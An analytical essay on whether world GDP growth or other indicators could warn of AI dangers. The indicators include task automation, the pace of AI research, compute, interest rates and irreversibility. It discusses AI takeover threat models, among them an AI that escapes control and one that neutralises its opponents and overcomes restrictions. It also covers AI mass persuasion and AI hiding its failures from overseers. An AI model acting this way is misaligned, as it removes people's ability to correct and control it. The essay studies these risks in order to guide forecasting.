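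Handing out some of the money would not fully solve the problem. If citizens depended on the state for their income and the state no longer needed their taxes, the payments would make them richer, but they would have little leverage over the people who set the amounts.

Kulveit and colleagues expect this process to come with apparent prosperity and substantial growth, which could hide what was happening. But the loss of influence doesn't require any particular growth rate. Suppose wages fall from 60% of output to 20% over twenty years. If output grows at 6% a year, total wages rise 7% over the period, and many workers might feel they were doing reasonably well. If output grows at 3%, total wages fall by 40%. Workers' share of income drops by two-thirds in both cases. Both growth rates are far below 30%, although the faster one might satisfy the productivity definition.

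Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organise and resist, perhaps to the point of major social conflict before AI has spread very far. He cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door, but people decide whether to go through it. He therefore thinks society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition.

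Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička's objection by arguing that AI would weaken the usual means of resistance. A strike matters less to an employer who can do without the strikers. The objection is therefore strongest while employers and armies still need people, and the disagreement is largely about whether people will resist during that period or after it. Growth figures are little help in telling which is happening. A country might grow at 3% because its citizens had successfully restricted AI, or because slow sectors were holding back the economy while citizens lost influence.

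Concentrated power is not necessarily catastrophic, either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment should explain how the influence becomes harmful and why courts, elections and other means of correction fail. Kulveit and colleagues try to explain this, but must rely on reasoning about a kind of society that has never existed.

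### Attacks with AI's help

An attacker may need help with only one specialised task, so AI could enable an attack without having most of the abilities that would speed up an economy. In 2020 Kokotajlo believed that dozens of governments and other groups could already cause an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or its long-term prospects, but that none could speed up world growth. AI might increase the number of groups able to cause such a catastrophe. It might also cause one by accident, or by making threats and carrying them out.

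Computer networks are an obvious target because software can attack them without new factories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that armies could do far more with AI that hacks systems faster and more cheaply than human experts.

World output would show no sign of an AI-assisted attack beforehand and would fall afterward. The COVID-19 pandemic, for comparison, cut world output by 2.7%. Someone relying on a growth threshold for warning would see growth move away from the threshold, and only after the attack had happened.

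AI companies already have to act on dangers that growth figures don't show, as OpenAI did when it tightened its security rules for Astra in a year of ordinary growth.

### Systems that nobody sells

Kokotajlo also imagines a cold war in which rival powers keep most of the best AI research off the market. World growth could accelerate, but doesn't because firms can't buy the technology. Cotra's condition about profitable use covers this case if outsiders know what the system can do, but Davidson's threshold and the doubling test would both miss it.

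Research of this kind could become much cheaper. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers technical problems that need several kinds of expert but whose solutions are cheap to check. Suppose a team of people would charge $5 million to work on such a problem and have an even chance of solving it, for an average of $10 million per success. An AI agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance, at $500 a try, would average $500,000 per success. These prices are invented, but they show why a government with plenty of chips might overtake one with better scientists, possibly even while its own recorded research spending fell.

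Some writers think the country or company leading in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead it could keep indefinitely and use to control world affairs. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reviews this idea and quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor and former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months might be decisive if AI improves quickly enough.

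### Persuasion on a large scale

Damage to public judgement is the hardest danger on Kokotajlo's list to put a date on, because there might be no single event that marks it. If AI-made propaganda left people much worse at working out what is true, they would also be worse at agreeing on how to govern AI.

This requires cheap, convincing conversation. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with earlier threats such as mass spam and online radicalisation, which societies learned about slowly and painfully, and they expect AI to change faster than people can adapt. They also note that harmful ideologies have always needed living believers, so a movement that killed or impoverished its followers tended to lose to its rivals. That limit would be weaker if AI systems could write, spread and develop an ideology themselves.

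They give one early, mostly harmless example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality that called itself Sydney. People shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Researchers then found that a few lines of instructions could make another company's model behave in much the same way.

If 100 million people each spent an hour a week talking to a persuasive AI, at ten cents an hour, the total would be $520 million a year. National accounts would record the same amount whether the conversations taught people history or convinced them that an election was fraudulent. Even Karnofsky's definitions might miss the harm, because a small yearly decline in how well a population reasons isn't obviously a change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

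The table compares the five changes that could happen without a boom. The costs are rough assumptions, and the percentages are shares of a world output of $120 trillion. If every cost were ten times higher, the largest would still be about 0.4% of world output, the same share that the Manhattan Project took of American output.

| Change | People involved | Yearly cost | Definitions that would miss it |
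|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes control | Nobody beyond its usual staff | $365 million (0.0003%) | Davidson's and the doubling test, and Cotra's if the system is too expensive for ordinary work |
| A government keeps power through surveillance | Thousands of officials | $5 billion (0.004%) | All the growth definitions |
| A small group carries out an attack | About a dozen | $10 million (0.00001%) | All the growth definitions, unless the same AI is widely useful |
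| A state keeps its best AI off the market | Thousands of researchers | $50 billion (0.04%) | Davidson's, the doubling test and the productivity definition |
| AI persuasion damages public judgement | A few hundred | $520 million (0.0004%) | All the growth definitions, and perhaps Karnofsky's |

### Whether lasting power needs factories

The atomic bomb can also serve as an example against the argument so far. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) shows that about 80% of the money went on plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and only 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. About 130,000 people worked on the project, nearly one in a thousand Americans. German physicists were not very far behind in their understanding, but Germany never came close to building the necessary industry. The United States spent about 0.4% of its GDP on the project in the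 peak year. A country with a tenth of its output would have had to spend roughly 4%.

If weapons designed by AI need mines, power stations and factories, the slow sectors that limit growth could also limit conquest. An AI system could design drones overnight but lack the factories and parts to build them. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that many countries rely on Chinese manufacturers for essential drone and robot parts, which China could withhold at a critical moment.

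Military dominance may also require more than better technology. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the first country to build superhuman AI would gain a decisive military advantage only if the advantage arrived suddenly, before rivals could stop the project by force or threats, and the AI undermined other countries' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. If AI spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, the leading country might gain no such advantage.

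Arguments for the opposite view also rely on industry. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a scenario in which robot factories build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. National accounts would record those purchases, but growth might still be lower than the definitions require. If these factories went from producing nothing to producing 5% of world output in two years, they would add about 2.5 percentage points a year to world growth, bringing it to a total below 6%.

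The need for factories is a good reason to doubt that a small group could conquer the world from a data centre, but a much weaker reason to doubt the other dangers. People who seize power inside an industrial country take control of its factories, power stations and army. Attackers need less industry to destroy things than it takes to build them, and persuasion works through phones and computers that people already own.

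### Whether dangerous systems would already be in wide use

Another objection is that, if Christiano's argument about slightly worse systems is right, nobody will build an AI able to overthrow a government before weaker versions have become important to the economy. In his discussion with Yudkowsky, Christiano expected trillions of dollars to go into research, chips and data centres before AI was overwhelming. A group hoping to surprise the world would have to outdo an industry that had already spent those trillions.

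Yudkowsky thought that prototypes would be much more advanced than anything on sale, because turning a prototype into a product takes so long. He also doubted that AI investment would affect the rest of the economy much, and said that the soaring value of Tesla and Bitcoin had had little effect on housing or steel. Christiano agreed about steel, which he thought might even decline as manufacturers switched to making computers.

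If Christiano is right and AI companies' revenue grows from $150 billion a year to $3 trillion in five years, the increase would equal about 2.4% of world output and add at most about half a percentage point a year to growth. If customers gained as much again from using the products, world growth would be about 4%. AI could therefore be in almost every office, and its dangers plain to the people using it, while world growth was still in the range economists would expect in a good year.

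This is a strong objection to the idea that danger would arrive without any warning. Widely used systems would fail in public, and people could learn from those failures, but the warning would not come from growth statistics.

### When the doubling comes too late

The doubling test can also give a reassuring result when it is already too late to prevent the danger. Kokotajlo argued this using two scenarios that separate the speed of AI development from the rate of economic growth.

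In one case, robots spread late and world growth jumps from 3% to 300%. This counts as a fast takeoff under the doubling test, but it is slow in every way that matters to Kokotajlo. There are small failures to learn from, many developers with different kinds of AI, and widespread alarm well before the most dangerous systems arrive.

His other scenario goes the opposite way. A government joins forces with a leading technology company and takes over the country's major computing centres. They use the computing power to build an AI with roughly human abilities. It is worse than people at recognising and handling objects, but better at science, poetry and predicting human behaviour, and it costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents. World output then doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year, partly because the AI is too expensive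 to change the economy quickly, and partly because it needs more computing power and has to overcome the restrictions people placed on it.

The price makes the delay plausible. At $10,000 an hour, eight hours of advice a day for a year would cost about $29 million, which a president or a billionaire could easily afford. An ordinary firm might want to pay $10 an hour. If the cost of running this system fell by a factor of 2.5 a year, about as fast as the computing power needed for training has fallen, it would reach that price in about seven and a half years. If the cost fell tenfold every year, it would take three.

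Suppose the AI starts work in 2030 and its opponents have lost by 2031. Growth stays at 3% until 2037, when the AI becomes cheap enough for most businesses. World output doubles over the four years from 2037 through 2040, and again during 2042. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, the kind that is supposed to give people time to prepare, but the four-year doubling began six years after the point of no return.

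Christiano would probably reply that a government rarely gets so far ahead of everyone else, and that many cheaper, weaker systems would be in use by 2030. The scenario depends on an unusually sudden jump in computing power. Economically, it requires only that the AI be worth its price to a few powerful people long before it is to ordinary businesses.

### Fast growth without danger

Growth can also rise without any comparable danger. If AI raised world growth to 30% while its developers kept it under control and many people shared the benefits, the growth would be explosive by Davidson's definition, but it would not be a sign that the point of no return had passed.

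World output can surge without new technology. If a war or a pandemic cut output by 60%, and people rebuilt the economy to its old size within four years, output would have risen 2.5 times from its low point. This would count as a complete four-year doubling under the doubling test, although the world would be no richer than before the disaster. If the disaster were an attack carried out with AI, the rebuilding would count as evidence of a gradual takeoff.

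National figures produce false alarms more often. Guyana's output grew by more than 60% in 2022 because it had recently started pumping oil. Ireland's recorded GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets such as patents onto their Irish books. Neither increase made much difference to the world total, and Guyana's added less than 0.01 percentage points to world growth.

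Anyone watching national output for an earlier sign of an AI boom therefore needs to check whether oil discoveries or accounting changes caused each surge. When statisticians change a method, they usually revise earlier years so the change doesn't look like growth, but they can't do that when a company actually moves its assets to another country.

A threshold of 30% growth in world output would probably never give a false alarm, except after a catastrophe, but growth might reach it too late. A 6% threshold might give earlier warning, but it would have given a false alarm in 2021, when world output grew by about 6% as economies reopened after the pandemic. Kokotajlo's 9% threshold would have avoided that false alarm, but growth might reach 9% only after AI had taken over a large share of human work.

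## Measures that do not depend on world output

Forecasters who find growth thresholds too slow, or too prone to false alarms, have proposed tracking how much work AI can do, how fast AI research is moving, how many chips and power stations AI runs on, what investors expect of it, or whether people could still reverse the changes it has made. Most of these are harder to measure than growth.

### How much work AI could do

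In 2023 Davidson proposed measuring a takeoff by the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that goes on in a worker's head. For a plumber, that includes diagnosing a leak but not tightening the pipe.

In Open Philanthropy's summary of the study, "readily" requires that firms can profit from adapting their work to the AI and can finish adapting within a year if they make it a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can automate email only once it can write more than a billion equally good ones a day.

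Davidson weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. If the world paid $50 trillion for work that year, and AI could do the tasks that earned $10 trillion of it, AI would score 20%. The weights are fixed, so automated work counts just as much after its price collapses, whereas its weight in growth statistics would gradually shrink toward zero.

He admits that 20% is an arbitrary starting point. At 5%, a single product such as a self-driving car might be enough to start the measurement, and by 50% AI might already be close to transforming the economy.

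To estimate how long the takeoff would last, he divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more effective computing power it takes to train an AI that can do every task than one that can do 20% of them. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, though he thought anything from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible. The speed is the yearly growth in effective computing power, found by multiplying the yearly improvements in algorithms, computation per dollar and spending. With human researchers alone, he expected it to roughly triple each year, which would make a 10,000-fold increase take about eight years. His simulations, in which AI speeds up its own development, gave the median of about three years mentioned earlier. One run in ten took less than ten months, and one in ten took more than twelve years.

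These estimates are now out of date. In 2023, the median date in Davidson's model for AI able to do all cognitive work was 2043. He thought AI at the time could automate less than 1% of tasks, because estimates of the AI market ran from $10 billion to $100 billion a year and automating 1% would add about $500 billion. Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, cited in Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026), estimate that the AI sector in the United States alone was producing about $250 billion by 2025. By Davidson's conversion, that is about 0.5% of the world's cognitive work, although customers may gain more than they pay. He also assumed that algorithms doubled in efficiency about once a year, while later estimates put the yearly improvement closer to a factor of 2.5.

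His measure needs no national accounts, but he concedes in his *Takeoff speeds report* that quantities like these are mostly "not straightforwardly measurable". Nobody keeps a list of the world's tasks with wages attached, and new tasks keep appearing. Deciding what firms could adapt to within a year also requires judging something that hasn't happened, as estimating potential growth does. AI companies have begun to rate how much of their own research AI does, but that research is a small and unusual part of the economy.

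### Capability and impact

Davidson measures capability, so he separates the takeoff of AI's abilities from the takeoff of its effects. If abilities rise suddenly but regulations are relaxed only over decades, the effects arrive slowly. If more advanced systems spread faster than earlier ones did, the effects arrive more abruptly than the abilities. In his extreme case, abilities rise gradually, but regulations prevent nearly all economic impact until an AI forcibly takes control.

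He thinks the takeoff in AI's effects probably matters more than the takeoff in its capabilities but is harder to forecast. He measures the economic effects by growth, for instance by how long annual world growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. He emphasises capability because output can lag far behind it. In his model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking would raise output only about fourfold if buildings, machines and technology stayed the same.

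He also points out that the capability measure has its own gap. His model can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to output, but not when AI would become superhuman at persuasion or deception, or understand its own situation. Those abilities may affect how dangerous AI is more directly than the share of office work it can do.

### The pace of AI research

AI companies' safety frameworks include a narrower measure of capability, which is how much AI can speed up AI progress. In 2025 Anthropic's policy included a threshold for AI that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. OpenAI's framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

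Doubling the pace of progress more than doubles the gains made in a year, because progress compounds. If effective computing power grows tenfold in an ordinary year, it grows a hundredfold in a year at twice the pace.

To apply a threshold based on the pace of AI progress, a company has to decide what counts as progress, estimate the ordinary pace, and compare the current pace with it. It could cross the threshold by hiring more people and buying more chips, with no help from AI. It could also stay below the threshold while AI doubled its researchers' productivity, if good ideas became harder to find at the same rate. Pace alone therefore doesn't show how much AI contributed. For many safety purposes that doesn't matter, because a sudden jump in ability is dangerous whatever its cause.

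Waiting for proof that research has sped up is a problem when research is fast, because more progress happens during the wait. If a company takes six months to confirm that the pace of progress has doubled, a year's worth of progress at the old pace happens in that time. At five times the old pace, fifteen months' worth happens in three months.

These thresholds are still much closer than world output to the feedback loop that could make AI dangerous, and they could give warning while economic growth was still 3%. Their main weakness is that the company does the measuring, and it may have to spend money or delay a product if it declares that it has crossed one. Outsiders have already found one such assessment poorly supported. A secret government laboratory has no reason to publish its assessments.

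### Chips, electricity and robots

Physical quantities are harder to dispute. Analysts can count chips, estimate how much electricity data centres use, and see factories from the air. A country that hides its best AI would struggle to hide the power stations that supply it, so construction might reveal a programme that never sold anything.

Computing capacity is a poor measure of an AI system's ability, however, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. If capacity stayed constant and algorithms became 2.5 times as efficient each year, training a system of a given ability would take about a sixth as much computation after two years.

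*Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a working paper on the Bank of Canada's website, tries to measure AI output by combining data-centre capacity, chip efficiency and algorithmic progress. On this measure, AI output grew by more than 2,500% in 2024 and again in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey put the growth at roughly 2,600% a year. They want statistical agencies to start separate accounts for AI alongside GDP, without changing GDP itself.

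It is just as well to keep growth in AI inputs separate from growth in output. If American statisticians counted the 2,600% rise in effective computation as ordinary growth in final output, with AI at 0.8% of spending throughout the year, their geometric averaging would put growth for the whole economy at over 10%, even if nothing else grew. But a 27-fold rise in effective computation doesn't give people 27 times as much of anything they want. The figure shows how fast the inputs to AI are growing, but little about how people use them.

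Trammell recommends energy use as a measure of how quickly we "spend the cosmic endowment", meaning the matter and energy that people could ever put to use. If an economy covered deserts with solar panels, its energy use would rise whatever happened to prices.

Robots matter most if they can build one another. If a robot working full time can build two more a year, a quarter of all robot work goes into building robots, and 10% of robots wear out each year, their number grows by 40% a year. Someone counting robots would notice this growth while they were still a tiny part of world output. The count would be a good early sign of the industrial strength that a war of conquest might need, but it would not detect an AI that took over a government by giving advice.

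### What interest rates could reveal

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, which are what lenders earn after inflation, should rise well before AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in twenty years, and no reason if they expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer lenders higher rates. Share prices are less useful as a measure, because fast growth might raise or lower them and the prospect of extinction would also lower them.

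The standard formula, with a risk of extinction added, is:

r = ρ + δ + γg

In the formula r = ρ + δ + γg, r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption per person, and γ is how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If γ is 1, a rise in g from 2% to 30% adds 28 percentage points to the interest rate. A 10% yearly chance of extinction adds 10 points.

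No investor is certain of either outcome, though, and a modest chance of one raises long-term interest rates much less than certainty would. The economists Andrews and Farboodi note that extinction and complete abundance have the same effect on a bond, since in both cases nobody has any use for the payment. If investors put a chance p on one or the other happening before the bond matures in T years, its price falls by the fraction p and its yearly return rises by about −ln(1 − p)/T.

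| Chance of extinction or complete abundance before the bond matures | Rise in a 10-year rate | Rise in a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7 points | 2.3 points |

So low rates are strong evidence that investors don't confidently expect either outcome soon, but only weak evidence that they have ruled it out. In the Mercatus Center podcast interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said that the American 30-year real rate was 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the historical range. He took this to mean that markets did not confidently expect 30% growth within the next couple of decades. He also thought that an expectation of 5% growth, though an astounding rate for the United States, would be hard to detect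 in interest rates.

### Evidence on interest rates

Chow and colleagues tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher 10-, 15- or 20-year real rates tended to be followed by faster economic growth over the same period. They found similar results for 89 countries, using real rates estimated from thirty years of professional inflation forecasts. They acknowledge that the simple comparison is only a correlation and that its data points overlap, so they also examined how rates moved with forecasters' growth expectations and with bursts of valuable patents. They again found that expected growth raises rates.

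None of those countries was expecting growth of 30% a year. Changes in interest rates around AI news are more relevant, and so far they have been the opposite of what expectations of such fast growth would predict. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major models. Long-term rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

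With γ set to 2, the standard formula implies that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be strange if good news about AI made investors expect less growth, so Andrews and Farboodi list other explanations. AI's gains might go to wealthy people who save a lot, which would push interest rates down, or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. They can't tell from their data which is right.

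Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces economist Caleb Maresca's summary of his model of how AI might shift wealth between households. In the model, AI that automates most human work raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the rate on safe loans falls almost to zero. By contrast, in his earlier model, from *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), rates could rise before any breakthrough because people raced to build up wealth. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that long-term rates moved in one direction after companies released models that anyone can download, and in the opposite direction after they released models that can't be downloaded.

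Estimates of the long-run real interest rate in the United States have risen by about one point since 2020, and some economists have attributed the rise to AI. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four such estimates during the three-day periods around AI news. The changes summed to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the first half of the decade, so the rise must have happened at other times. Christensen and Rudebusch regard its cause as a puzzle.

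Interest rates are hard to use as a warning sign when economists disagree about whether a rise or a fall is the warning. Even if the theory of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish is right, investors may be wrong. In their original blog post, they interpreted the low rates of the time as a sign that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly underestimating it. Someone who expects extinction can profit from that belief only if other investors come to share it while there is still time to spend the money.

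*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025 and were forecast to spend about double that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so the spending shows that their managers expect a great deal from AI. Bond prices reflect a broader set of views, because people with no stake in data centres also trade bonds.

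Interest rates would respond only to changes in expected growth or in the expected risk of death. If savers expected a dictatorship that kept the economy growing at 3% and its citizens alive, they would have no new reason to spend, so rates would not react.

### Changes that people can't undo

In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone define transformative AI by how hard its effects would be to reverse, and they describe three levels. Narrowly transformative AI brings practically irreversible change to one part of society, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI does so across most important aspects of life. Radically transformative AI causes change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

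Their lowest level covers cases that the growth definitions miss. AI that permanently changed the balance of power between armies would qualify even if it had no commercial use. AI that made one country's dictatorship practically impossible to remove would also qualify, if we count government as a part of society.

The definition is also close to Kokotajlo's point of no return, but broader. Societies have made many irreversible changes that did no great harm, such as adopting electricity, which few countries could now give up. Someone using irreversibility as a sign of danger would still have to ask who had lost what.

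The main difficulty is dating an irreversible change. In 1700 a well-informed observer might have guessed that European dominance would last, but could hardly have proved it. People usually learn that a change is permanent when they try to reverse it and fail, so a definition based on irreversibility works best for historians.

Analysts might be able to track how hard a change is becoming to undo. If an army replaced its logistics staff with AI, an auditor could ask how many months it would take to train people to do the work again. An estimate that rose from two months to five years would be a warning, and the auditor would not need to judge how capable the AI was. Governments would have to collect these estimates deliberately, and an organisation that had come to depend on AI might prefer not to make them.

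### Kokotajlo's five conditions

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by the things that make one safer. He lists five conditions:

- Warning shots: smaller failures happen before any catastrophic one, and people can learn from them.
- Diversity: the important AI systems differ from one another, and are not all adjusted copies of one model.
- Risk awareness: many more people are much more worried about AI.
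- Many competing projects: progress is spread widely and not concentrated in a few hands.
- A visibly strange world: new technologies have already changed a great deal, quickly.

The more of these conditions hold in the period leading up to the first major potential point of no return, the slower the takeoff. Mixed cases are possible, such as a world with many competing projects whose systems are all very similar.

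Some features of a slow takeoff are easy to check without measuring world output. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 release dates, about one every five or six weeks, and these came from four companies, so progress was not confined to a single project. Surveys can measure risk awareness. Warning shots are harder to interpret, because an AI that fails in small ways might simply be unable to hide its failures, and a year without warning shots could mean either that systems were safe or that they had become better at hiding failures.

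The list has no weights, so two people could agree on whether each condition held and still disagree about whether the takeoff was slow. It also becomes clear only afterwards which period was crucial. Not everyone would choose the same five conditions. Many competing projects, for example, make it harder for one group to seize power but may make it harder for everyone to agree to stop.

For readers who wanted a number, he thought the market value of the leading AI projects was a significantly better proxy than world output. It responds to expectations within minutes and concerns the right companies. But it also rises when investors are merely excited, and could fall when a government bans a dangerous product. It also leaves out secret state projects, which have no share price.

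### Matching the measure to the danger

Growth is still a public and neutral measure, and no AI company can change it much by choosing a flattering test. Davidson values it because it goes along with military power, technological progress and a civilisation's total capacity to produce. He also expects growth to stay level or slow down unless AI or one of a few other possible breakthroughs speeds it up, so a large and lasting acceleration with no other obvious cause would be good evidence that AI was responsible.

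Trammell doubts that any single measure will do. Besides energy use, he recommends combining interest rates with the value of a statistical life to estimate how well off people are becoming. The value of a statistical life is what people would pay to avoid a small risk of death, scaled up to a whole life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. People pay more for safety as their lives get better and each dollar matters less to them. He tentatively allows that growth might be a fair measure of how fast the world seems to be changing, if people give things attention roughly in proportion to what they spend on them.

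The same reasoning applies to warnings. In the table, "early" means a measure would probably change in time for people to act, "late" means it would change only when little or no time was left, and "none" means it might never change. These marks are rough judgements.

| Measure | AI research speeds itself up | AI escapes control | Rule by surveillance | Attack using AI | State hides its best AI | Mass persuasion | Gradual loss of influence |
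|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output growth | Late | Late | None | None | None | None | Late |
| Tasks AI could do | Early | Early | None | Late | None | None | Early |
| Pace of AI research | Early | Early | None | None | None | None | None |
| Chips, electricity and robots | Late | None | None | None | Early | None | None |
| Interest rates | Unclear | Unclear | None | Unclear | None | None | None |
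| Irreversibility | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late | Late |
| Kokotajlo's five conditions | Late | Early | None | Early | None | None | Early |

Measuring how many tasks AI can do would give late warning of an attack, because an attacker needs only one narrow skill, which AI might have when it could do only 5% of the world's work. The five conditions would give late warning of automated research if the leading company kept its best models to itself, because its rivals would seem to be keeping up until it released one.

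No measure in the table gives early warning of rule by surveillance or of mass persuasion. Both can happen with cheap, fairly weak systems, so measures of capability or investment would detect little. Researchers could use more direct political measures, such as counting how many police officers and officials a government needs to stay in power, or testing over several years how well people can tell true news from false. For the gradual loss of influence, the share of income that goes to wages is more directly relevant than growth and is already in the national accounts.

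Tracking many measures at once raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of seven measures gave a false alarm in 5% of years, independently of the others, at least one would do so in about 30% of years, and officials might stop paying attention. Economic growth of 30% would rarely be a false alarm, so it is useful for confirming what faster measures have indicated, provided that nobody waits for the confirmation before acting.
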